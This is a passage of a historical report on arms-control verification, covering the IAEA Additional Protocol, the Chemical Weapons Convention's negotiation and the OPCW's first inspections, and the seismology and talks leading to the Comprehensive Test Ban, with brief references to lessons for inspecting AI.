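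In 1993 the agency's staff began a broader reform, which they called Programme 93+2 because they meant to finish it in two years, before the treaty's 1995 review conference. They divided their proposed measures into those that the agency could take under existing agreements and those that needed new legal powers. In 1995 the Board accepted the first set, which included environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator admits.

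The second set took longer. Governments worried about the cost, about companies' secrets and about letting inspectors into places without nuclear material. A committee open to all members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. The negotiation took about nine months, the same as the previous committee's in 1970–71. Before it began, governments and the agency had spent about five years after the discoveries in Iraq on studies, trials and debate about which new powers the agency needed.

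A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its relevant research, the manufacture of equipment such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, and every building on its nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question about the state's declarations.

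### Thirty years of signing up

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and even governments that chose to sign one took years to bring it into force. The European Union's fifteen members signed in 1998, but their protocols did not enter into force until 2004, after all fifteen had completed their approval procedures. The United States also signed in 1998 and brought its protocol into force in 2009. The number of states with a protocol in force did not pass 100 until 2010.

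By 30 June 2025, the number of states with an Additional Protocol had reached 144, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought the total to at least 146. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements without a Protocol in mid-2025, among them Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Brazil has argued that it should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

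After a country accepts the Protocol, the agency has to study its declarations, often for years, before it will conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2025 it reached this conclusion for 75 states, as the EEAS notes, and was still working on 63 others. The agency also keeps revising how it decides where to inspect. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to get material for a bomb by each possible route, then concentrate on the quickest routes and the most sensitive materials. In 2019 the agency began a project to make these estimates more consistent. It settled the procedure in 2024 and had applied it to 45 states by mid-2025.

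A smaller fix was just as slow. States with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of the usual procedures through a "small quantities protocol". The original version didn't require even an initial report, so the agency had to take these states' word for how little they had. The Board tightened the text in 2005, but the old version still applied in 13 states twenty years later. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

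Iraq's secret programme led to a new text in six years, but after thirty-five years the text still does not bind every state. This one case suggests that a shock does more to get a text written than to get reluctant states to accept it, though governments might move faster if the next shock frightened them more. The agency moved fastest where it could use powers it already had, as with environmental sampling.

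Countries that sell nuclear technology could speed up adoption of the Protocol by making it a condition of sale. The United States has not done so in its planned nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report of November 2026. The proposed inspection terms use the Protocol's notice periods of two and 24 hours, but only for declared sites. They would not let inspectors search for a hidden plant, as inspectors had needed to do in Iraq. Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory", but acknowledged that the Protocol gives more access.

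States can also stop applying the Protocol. Iran agreed to apply it under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers but stopped in 2021, after the United States had withdrawn from the deal. In June 2025 military attacks hit several of Iran's nuclear sites, and it has not let inspectors back into them. In July the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). By June 2026 the agency had been without access for almost a year (IAEA, 2026) and could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At the 60 per cent enrichment that Iran had reached, that is about ten significant quantities.

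## 1968 to 1992: negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1968, the year they finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the diplomats in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on their agenda. They agreed on a biological weapons ban by 1971 but did not finish the Chemical Weapons Convention until September 1992. The biological treaty has no inspectors, whereas the chemical treaty lets inspectors into army depots and private factories, which the Soviet Union refused to accept until 1987.

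Bernauer's guide for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), covers the talks up to the end of 1989. He wrote it while they were still going on, so he could not know which remaining disputes would prove serious.

### Why biological weapons came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production or storage, and some forty states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. American forces drew new attention to the subject in the 1960s by using herbicides and tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam. The United States, which had not joined the Protocol, denied that these were chemical weapons.

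This made a chemical ban look hopeless to some officials. Perry Robinson (1998) reports in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* that the British minister Fred Mulley made this point in cabinet in July 1968, shortly before Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Britain submitted a draft in 1969. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised to destroy the American stock.

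The two governments argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be much use in battle, so a country that cheated would gain little and a treaty would not need strict inspections. Armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly, so a ban on those would need inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would not admit. Bernauer is sceptical of this reasoning because military leaders saw some value in chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up.

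The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned countries wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet bloc agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and the UN General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention that December. It entered into force in March 1975. Governments that feared the chemical talks would lapse won an article obliging the parties to continue them, but the article set no deadline.

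The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the five, joined the treaty but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. So at least one major power thought cheating would bring enough advantage to be worth the trouble. Inspectors might not have caught it, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes. The treaty still has no inspectorate.

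### Scientists in chemical plants

Pugwash, the network of scientists that also discussed the test ban, held its first meeting on chemical and biological weapons in 1959. Participants concluded that controlling these weapons by inspection seemed "incomparably more difficult" than controlling atomic weapons. In 1964 Pugwash set up a study group on biological weapons. The group worked closely with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sweden founded in 1966.

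Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist, joined SIPRI in 1968 and wrote more of its six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare than anyone else, according to Arms Control Law's *JPPR*. The volumes came out between 1971 and 1975, but SIPRI began sending draft chapters to the Geneva delegations in late 1968. The study's writers were told to imagine a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation as their reader, because rich countries could do such research themselves.

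Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, introduced his colleague Henry Kissinger to the case for controlling biological weapons. Perry Robinson considers Kissinger the main influence on Nixon's decision to renounce them. SIPRI, however, opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because it thought leaving out chemical weapons would amount to condoning their use.

In 1974 Pugwash set up another study group, on chemical weapons. Over the next eighteen years 312 people from 38 countries attended its 25 meetings. Its members tried out inspections at chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Industry leaders learned what a treaty might require of their companies, partly from the visits but more from planning them.

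The study group also looked for ways to check an industry from its records. An American research institute had designed a scheme to track phosphorus, which all the main nerve agents contain, through a country's industrial accounts. Such accounts have the same weakness as the bookkeeping at a large nuclear fuel plant, where a small percentage error can amount to a large quantity. If a country's industry handled 200,000 tonnes of phosphorus compounds a year and could account for 99 per cent of them, 2,000 tonnes would be unaccounted for. In 1987, France wanted to let each country keep a chemical stockpile of up to that weight for its security while others disarmed.

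In 1990 and 1991 the group and SIPRI studied thiodiglycol, a chemical that Iraq had bought on the world market to make mustard gas. Textile companies use it as a solvent, and other companies make ordinary products from it. The researchers traced who normally made and used it to compare rival proposals for detecting diversion to weapons. According to Perry Robinson, their findings affected the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

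Perry Robinson took part in most of this work, so he had reason to think it mattered, but he is cautious about its effect. He accepts that the chemical industry might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, though he thinks it would probably have joined more slowly and with more friction.

### From rival drafts to a shared one

Governments' first drafts of a chemical weapons treaty differed widely. In 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a ban modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, with no international inspectors. Japan suggested in 1974 that governments start with a partial ban and extend it to more chemicals as verification improved. Britain's 1976 draft provided for on-site inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

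The United States and the Soviet Union held their own talks from 1976 to 1980. They agreed that the treaty should cover all chemical weapons, which largely ended interest in a partial ban. They also agreed that a state could ask to inspect a site in another country, but the Soviet Union insisted on a right to refuse. The talks stopped as relations worsened.

Until March 1980, the Geneva committee discussed chemical weapons only in full sessions and informal consultations. That month it set up a working group, at first only to "define" the issues for negotiation, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The committee, renamed the Conference on Disarmament in 1984, met for about six months a year and took every decision by consensus.

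In November 1983 the United States held a workshop on verification at Tooele, Utah, where its army had a pilot plant for destroying chemical weapons. Fifty diplomats from thirty countries came. The Federation of American Scientists records that every Warsaw Pact country except Romania declined the invitation.

Vice President George Bush presented a complete American draft on 18 April 1984. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, but the Conference used it as the basis for the "rolling text", a joint draft that delegates updated at the end of each session. They put disputed wording in brackets and objections in footnotes. This let a government help write an article without committing itself to the treaty, and the delegates did not have to start again every year.

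### Telling weapons from ordinary chemicals

The negotiators needed a definition that covered chlorine in an artillery shell but not chlorine at a waterworks. Under the final treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone makes or keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so they also needed lists of chemicals to monitor. The Soviet bloc proposed banning the commercial production of a family of phosphorus compounds needed to make certain nerve agents. Western governments refused because companies used them in legitimate products. In 1985 Sweden suggested grouping chemicals by how much risk they posed, with different rules for each group. The final treaty has three lists, called schedules.

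| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close precursors with little other use | Sarin | Each state may have no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Higher-risk chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Companies declare what they make and use; for most of these chemicals, inspectors visit plants that handle over ten tonnes a year |
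| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Companies declare production; inspectors may visit plants that make over 200 tonnes a year |

Some chemical plants make none of the listed chemicals but could switch to making them. Delegates were still arguing about these plants in June 1992, according to the *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) by the chairman of the Conference on Disarmament's chemical weapons committee. The treaty delayed inspections of these plants until its fourth year in force.

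Companies also worried that inspectors would take their trade secrets. In 1988 the negotiators decided that countries should try out the routine inspection procedures on their own plants. Many Eastern, Western and non-aligned countries did so, and the Conference reviewed their results in 1989. That year delegates also added an annex on protecting confidential information.

In September 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies together at a conference in Canberra, where industry representatives backed a worldwide ban. Their motives were probably partly commercial. Iraq's purchases had led governments to restrict exports of chemicals that could go into weapons, and companies may have preferred one set of international rules to a growing number of national ones.

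### Inspections on demand

Besides routine inspections, the treaty needed a way to look for hidden weapons. The American draft of 1984 provided for challenge inspections at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. They applied only to government sites, because the US Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. Because the Soviet state owned the factories, the draft would have opened almost all Soviet industry to these inspections. In April 1986 the United States extended the rule to private plants that supplied the government, but the Soviet Union wanted every private plant included.

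In 1986, Britain proposed a compromise under which a state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it.

The Soviet position changed rapidly under Mikhail Gorbachev. In the spring of 1987 his government admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons and announced it had stopped making them. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. The Soviet government later accepted the American terms, which were stricter than the British ones. In October 1987 it showed its weapons to about 130 representatives of 51 states at its Shikhany base. In early 1990 it sent the Conference on Disarmament a paper on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility.

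The American government then backed away from unlimited inspections, which may have been easier to propose when Moscow was sure to refuse them. Once Moscow had accepted, foreign inspectors might demand to see American military projects that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia proposed giving the inspected country more control over what inspectors saw.

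Under the final treaty, a challenge inspection works like this:

- A state names a site and explains its suspicion. The Executive Council, the organisation's governing board of 41 states, has twelve hours to stop the inspection, and three quarters of its members must vote to do so.
- The host gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land.
- The inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site while they negotiate with the host over access.
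- The host must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
- Inside, the host may cover equipment, put away papers and limit the inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it keeps something from them, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying.

The last of these rules, known as managed access, makes it easier for a state to admit inspectors to a secret site, but also gives a cheat some room to hide things. A cheat would have four and a half days to clean up, although inspectors would watch the exits for part of that time and chemical traces can be hard to remove.

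### The last disputes

The superpowers also had to trust each other's figures. In late 1987 the Soviet Union said it had no more than 50,000 tons of chemical weapons. NATO estimates ran to 300,000 tons, and sometimes 700,000. By the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly cut its estimate to around 50,000 tons. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to exchange data on their stocks and check it through inspections before the treaty entered into force.

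They also had to agree on how to disarm. The treaty would give states ten years to destroy their weapons, and France feared that countries with small stocks would run out while those with large ones were still armed. It proposed letting every party keep or build a stock of 1,000 to 2,000 tons until the last two years, then withdrew the idea in 1988 after nearly everyone objected. In 1989 Bush, by then president, wanted to keep 2 per cent of the American stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. His government also wanted to complete a new generation of shells and bombs.

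As late as 1989 the negotiators' mandate excluded final drafting of the treaty, and the United States opposed changing that. In February 1991 the Conference on Disarmament called for "final elaboration at the earliest date", according to its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991). In May President Bush dropped the 2 per cent reserve and promised to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force.

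In February 1992 Russia, which had inherited the Soviet stockpile, said it could not guarantee to destroy the weapons within ten years. The negotiators let states destroy less in the early years and more later, and allowed extensions if the full membership approved them.

The committee's German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, then wrote compromises on the unresolved points, and governments had to accept or reject his text as a whole. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that China and Pakistan had wanted weaker wording because they feared intrusive inspections of their chemical industries. The Conference nevertheless agreed the treaty on 3 September 1992 and sent it to the UN General Assembly with a plan for a preparatory commission.

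### How far the Cold War caused the delay

Spring (1992), in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, counted 23 years of negotiations. Von Wagner's note gives 1961 as the start of discussions and 1983 as the start of negotiations under a formal mandate. Other starting points give these results:

| Starting point | Date | Time to the agreed text |
|---|---|---|
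| Chemical and biological weapons go on the Geneva agenda | 1968 | 24 years |
| US-Soviet talks begin | 1976 | 16 years |
| Geneva working group | March 1980 | 12½ years |
| American draft | April 1984 | 8 years and 4 months |
| Soviet Union accepts challenge inspections | August 1987 | 5 years |
| Bush drops the 2 per cent reserve | May 1991 | 1 year and 4 months |

Politics probably explains most of the delay before 1987. Bernauer attributes the Soviet change of mind mainly to changes inside the Soviet bloc, and it did not depend on any new inspection technology. The superpowers' nuclear talks also sped up in the late 1980s.

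Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran alarmed governments but did not by themselves break the deadlock in the treaty talks. Iraq began using chemical weapons on a significant scale in 1984, and UN investigators confirmed that year that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used. Governments tightened export controls, but the talks made only modest progress in 1984 and 1985. In January 1989, after several more years of attacks, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Bernauer found that the Conference still made no significant progress that year on the main political disputes.

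According to von Wagner's note, negotiators felt real urgency only from 1991. The war with Iraq that year, in which American and allied troops prepared for gas attacks, may have contributed. But Bush's concessions and the end of the Cold War came at about the same time, so the effects of all three are hard to separate.

The technical work would have taken years even if the two sides had been friendly. Negotiators took a little over eight years to turn the American draft into a treaty, but the Conference met for only about half of each year, so they had roughly four years of sessions, some of which they spent on political disputes. A determined group working all year round might therefore have finished in three or four years, though this is a guess.

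That estimate assumes that the workshops and plant visits of the 1970s and early 1980s had already taken place. They did not delay the negotiations, because the governments were deadlocked anyway.

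## 1993 to 2000: ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention and setting up its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Inspectors from the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began their first inspection on 1 June, 33 days later. They could start so soon after the treaty took effect because governments had already paid for more than four years of preparation.

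### The sixty-fifth ratification

The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The earliest possible date was therefore 13 January 1995, and officials in The Hague at first planned for it. They expected that the final 180 days of preparation could begin as early as 16 July 1994, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997).

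States ratified much more slowly than that. Britain was only the 51st state to ratify, in May 1996. The total had reached 58 by late July, according to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, more than 27 months after the date in the plan.

Ratification was probably slow partly because the treaty required governments to pass laws obliging private companies to report on their chemicals and admit inspectors. But many governments ratified first and left the laws for later. By the end of 1997 only about thirty of the 105 parties had told the OPCW of any such law, so legislation cannot explain the whole delay. Some governments may have been waiting for the United States and Russia, the only two countries that openly possessed chemical weapons.

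Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified the convention when Hungary did, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). Both governments supported the treaty, but many Republicans in the US Congress had doubts about it, and Russia would have to spend billions of dollars destroying its stocks. In September 1996 the Clinton administration had postponed a Senate vote it expected to lose.

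Hungary's ratification gave the United States and Russia a deadline. The treaty would now take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without them, and its members would meet soon afterwards to elect a governing council and agree a budget. The Independent pointed out that both countries would have to ratify to attend. It also said, wrongly, that they would have to destroy their stocks anyway because they had signed. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

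The Russian parliament missed the deadline and did not approve the treaty until the autumn. José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who became the OPCW's first director-general, called persuading Russia his "top priority", the Acronym Institute reported. Russia became a member in December 1997, too late for a seat on the first Executive Council. *Implementation of the CWC After the Second Session* (Kelle 1997) explains that the members held their second conference early largely because of this delay. They elected Russia to a seat at that conference, starting in May 1998.

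The deadline seems to have prompted other governments to ratify too. Twenty-two states ratified during the 180 days, a third as many as in the previous 45 months. The treaty could set such a deadline only because it did not need any particular state's ratification to enter into force. If it had needed Russia's, the 180 days could not have started until November 1997, and the Russian parliament would have had less reason to hurry.

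### What the preparatory commission did

The signatories created a preparatory commission on the day the treaty opened for signature, and it met in The Hague less than four weeks later. It eventually had 162 member states, which took every decision by consensus. Nearly thirty groups of experts did the detailed work on subjects such as confidentiality, analytical chemistry and inspecting storage sites.

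The commission adopted budgets of 115.5 million Dutch guilders for its ordinary work from 1993 and another 30.4 million for the final 180 days, roughly 80 million US dollars in all. The largest annual budget was for 1994, when an early start still seemed possible. Two weeks before the treaty took effect, 97 governments still owed a total of 11 million guilders for the final phase.

The commission had 123 staff posts until Hungary ratified. It could then expand to 229 posts, but had filled only 175 by mid-April 1997. *Progress in The Hague* (1993), a quarterly review of the commission's work, had forecast that the OPCW would need a headquarters staff of 500 to 800.

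The experts wrote specifications for the inspectors' equipment, from reusable boots to neutron devices that can show what is inside a sealed shell. The staff bought about 15,000 items and checked them against the specifications, and several governments tested the most important items. The OPCW's laboratory opened near The Hague in September 1996.

The OPCW also needed outside laboratories that could analyse samples reliably, and these were hard to find. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) describes a trial in which 23 laboratories received samples with chemicals added. Eight identified all the chemicals, and nine reported chemicals that were not there. By the end of 1997, after further trials, only seven laboratories met every requirement.

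### Twenty weeks of training

In December 1993 the OPCW Preparatory Commission heard that an early start would strain its staff, especially in buying equipment, setting up the laboratory and training inspectors. A group of 148 trainees began their course in early January 1997, two months after Hungary's ratification started the 180-day waiting period. The course took about 20 weeks and finished on 31 May, the day before the first inspection. The waiting period was barely long enough, even though most of the recruiting was already done.

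The OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) reports that 146 trainees were still on the course in May. The OPCW appointed 110 inspectors and four assistants from 45 countries, and kept seven trainees on probation. It did not appoint the other 25, who were citizens of countries that had not ratified the convention.

The same document advertised for about 90 more trainees. A chemical industry specialist needed a degree and at least six years of practical work in chemical plants, or ten for the senior grade. Munitions specialists needed six years' experience with explosives and some experience handling chemical agents. Applications closed in July 1997, and the OPCW planned to start training in January 1998. The new inspectors would therefore be ready around June 1998, a year after the advertisement, even though the OPCW already had a course and equipment for training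 them.

It is unclear how much of the four years the inspectorate needed. The convention could have entered into force in January 1995 at the earliest, twenty months before the laboratory opened, so inspectors starting then would probably have had less support. But the slow ratification did not produce more inspectors, because training began only once the date of entry into force was known. A well-funded commission in a hurry could perhaps have been ready in two years, as governments had planned.

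### Questions still open on the first day

Extra time did little to settle the questions on which governments disagreed, since any one of them could block a decision. The commission's final report lists 63 unresolved points, including:

- which equipment inspectors could use
- who would pay for inspectors to watch a country destroy its weapons
- when to notify a country of a challenge inspection
- how to tell whether shells made between 1925 and 1946 were still usable as weapons
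- how to treat plants that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin
- which munitions and equipment counted as chemical weapons

The members settled some of these at their first conference, from 6 to 23 May 1997. According to the Acronym Institute, they argued over the director-general's contract until the early hours of the last day, which delayed the first budget. They also disagreed about the equipment list and an American proposal that the OPCW pay most of the cost of inspecting US weapons destruction and claim the money back later. They approved the equipment list and the budget on the last day. At the end of the year, they still hadn't agreed on who should pay for inspecting weapons sites or which old shells were usable.

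### The first inspections

Inspectors went first to an American plant that was already destroying chemical weapons. By the end of 1997 they had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. They had visited all 34 declared weapons factories, many of which no longer existed as weapons factories, along with 26 storage sites and 24 facilities that handled the most dangerous chemicals. By the end of 2002 they had completed about 1,300 inspections in 51 countries, according to the OPCW.

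Inspectors spent 61 per cent of their days in 1997 watching the United States destroy weapons. From August, roughly thirty of them were always present across three American plants. The OPCW's guideline was 120 inspection days a year for each inspector, so keeping thirty there for a full year would have needed about ninety people, most of the first class of inspectors. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original deadline of April 2007.

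Inspections of commercial plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle of the treaty's three risk groups, did not start until November. Inspectors visited four of the 108 plants open to inspection that year.

Inspectors also carried no instruments for analysing chemicals on any inspection in 1997, and relied on the host country's equipment. The OPCW's main instrument identifies the chemicals in a sample by comparing them with a library of known substances. To protect trade secrets, it needed a "blinded" mode to hide anything not relevant to the treaty. Final tests had begun but not finished by the end of the year, and the library probably covered less than a tenth of the relevant listed chemicals. In 37 inspections, host countries also restricted the use of equipment that the OPCW's members had approved.

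The inspectorate was therefore inspecting declared weapons within weeks of the convention's entry into force, but it took much longer to be able to detect violations in the chemical industry.

### Late and missing declarations

Inspectors depended on countries to declare what they had. Only 31 of the 87 original parties sent their declarations within the required 30 days. By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 parties had sent them, but many were incomplete.

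The United States was one of the countries with incomplete declarations. It had declared its weapons but not its commercial plants, because Congress had not passed the necessary law. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) reported that this weakened the American position towards Iran, which had declared nothing, and India, whose declaration left out suspected work on nerve agents. Congress passed the law in October 1998. OPCW inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000, seven years after the United States signed the treaty.

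The bill that Leklem described would also let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow. It would forbid inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. American officials disliked these provisions but did not expect anyone to use them. A legislature can thus weaken inspection rules that took diplomats years to negotiate, even after approving the treaty.

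The missing declarations also made it hard to judge how many inspectors the OPCW needed. Its first budget assumed far more plants than countries declared.

| Type of site | Number assumed in the 1997 budget | Number declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plants | 950 | 265 |
| Schedule 3 plants | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

Governments disagreed about whether the estimates were too high or the declarations too few. Both were probably true, since the declared figures left out American industry. The OPCW also could not easily check the declarations it received. It could not reconcile the importer's figures with the exporter's for 91 per cent of the declared transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals between countries.

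The OPCW finished 1997 with 36 million guilders of its 89 million budget unspent. It had overestimated some of its costs, but it also lacked the staff to hire people and buy equipment quickly when members' late payments arrived. It had 350 staff at the end of the year, and an official told the radio programme Common Ground that it had planned to have 405.

### Seven years per inspector

OPCW staff work on fixed-term contracts, and their total service cannot normally exceed seven years. The rule lets citizens of more countries serve and discourages people from making a lifelong career there, but it also means the OPCW keeps losing experienced people. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say that the limit causes a "brain drain", and they want any AI inspectorate to learn from it.

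The OPCW reportedly has about 100 inspectors now. If nobody stayed longer than seven years, it would have to replace at least fourteen a year. If recruitment took as long as it did in 1997, the OPCW would need to start looking for each replacement about a year before the inspector left.

### The inspections that nobody has requested

No country used its right to demand a challenge inspection in the treaty's first year. None is known to have done so since, even though chemical attacks continued in Syria after it joined the treaty in 2013.

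Leklem's account of the first year suggests one reason. The United States suspected Iran of having chemical weapons, but it was in a poor position to demand an inspection while its own declaration was incomplete. Governments may also fear exposing their intelligence sources or facing a demand in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected country. They propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

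The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but in nearly thirty years the OPCW has never had to test whether a government under real suspicion would admit its inspectors on time.

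## 1963 to 1996: the seismologists' work and the negotiation of the Comprehensive Test Ban

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 left underground tests legal, largely because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismologists solved most of the technical problem within a few years, but an attempt at a full ban failed in 1980, and negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did not begin until January 1994. By then, a group of government experts had spent more than seventeen years designing a network to monitor such a ban. Diplomats finished the treaty in two years and eight months.

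### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake, continued

The experts of 1958 had relied on the direction of the first small movement of the ground, which proved hard to read. The method that replaced it compares the magnitudes that seismologists calculate from two kinds of wave produced by the same event. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior and shake the ground about once a second. Surface waves travel along the outside and shake it about once every twenty seconds. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault that may be kilometres long, which produces strong surface waves. An explosion starts in a small space and is over almost at once, so its surface waves are weak compared with its body waves.

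A ten-kiloton bomb exploded in hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan would have a body-wave magnitude of 5.2, according to a common formula for that area, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, where *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Its surface-wave magnitude might be about 3.5, compared with near 5 for a shallow earthquake of the same body-wave magnitude. Magnitudes are logarithmic, so the explosion's surface waves would be about thirty times smaller, and seismologists would be unlikely to confuse the two.

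A one-kiloton bomb in the same rock has a body-wave magnitude of only 4.45, and distant stations may be unable to distinguish its surface waves from background vibration. A country could also try decoupling, Albert Latter's idea of muffling a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. The United States tested the idea in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and found that the signal was about 70 times weaker. That would lower the magnitude of the one-kiloton bomb by about 1.8, to roughly 2.6. Earthquakes of that size are very common, as are blasts and collapses in mines. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report for the US Congress, lists all three among the events an analyst has to rule out.

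Seismologists found two ways to deal with weaker signals. One was to build arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more. When a computer lines up and adds their recordings, the signal grows faster than the random noise. With 25 seismometers, the signal stands out about five times better, so the array can detect events about 0.7 of a magnitude smaller. The other was to put stations closer to the places they wanted to monitor. Stations within about 2,000 kilometres can record rapid vibrations that fade before they reach more distant ones. Explosions produce strong compression waves and relatively weak sideways-shaking waves, and *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions* (2000) describes the ratio between them as an efficient way to separate explosions from earthquakes.

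By 1969 leading seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, had assessed these methods for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI. They found that a global network of 50 to 100 good stations could easily detect tests of ten kilotons or more. Detecting tests between one and ten kilotons would depend on the local geology, and smaller tests would be difficult to detect, especially if muffled. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (Sykes and Evernden, 1982), by two American seismologists, argued that networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide small explosions. Not everyone in the American government agreed, but by then the argument was about explosions of around a kiloton, far below the 20 kilotons that had worried American scientists in 1959.

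### Why the talks of 1977 to 1980 stopped

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This did little to slow weapons development. President Jimmy Carter wanted a full ban, and in October 1977 his government began talks with the Soviet Union and Britain.

Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives the most detailed account of these talks and the later ones. She ran Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992 and then reported on the negotiations from Geneva, so she may give campaigners more credit than a diplomat would.

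At first the Soviet Union wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for civil engineering, resisted intrusive inspection and insisted that France and China join before the treaty took effect. In the first year it offered to suspend its civil explosions and moved closer to the Western position on verification. But American opposition grew as a ban became more likely. Officials in the Department of Energy and the armed forces argued that the Soviet Union could cheat with small explosions. The weapons laboratories said they also needed occasional tests to be sure old warheads still worked, and British weapons scientists supported them.

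Carter tried to win over these opponents by proposing a ban that would last only five years, then only three, and by allowing very small nuclear explosions, but the concessions satisfied nobody. In 1979 Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister, with plans for a new submarine missile whose warheads would need testing. Later that year Iranian revolutionaries took American diplomats hostage in Tehran and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. After Ronald Reagan won the November 1980 election, the United States asked to suspend the talks, and they never resumed.

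### Three trials without a treaty

The seismologists carried on in a separate forum, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member, traces the group to a one-off meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, came away convinced that such meetings would achieve nothing without a standing group and a clear task. The Geneva disarmament committee set up the GSE on 22 July 1976, and it first met eleven days later. The United States and India attended that session, and the Soviet Union had joined by the fourth. The committee also invited countries that were not its members, including Australia and Norway.

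The Group had to specify a network of seismic stations, the communications between them and the centres that would process their data. Governments that disagreed about a test ban could all send experts, because specifying a network left them free to decide later whether it was good enough. The Group outlasted the talks between the three powers and kept working through the early 1980s, when a treaty looked very unlikely.

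It divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, with measurements such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which countries would send only on request. This division suited the 1970s, when analysts measured seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex over the world's weather-reporting network.

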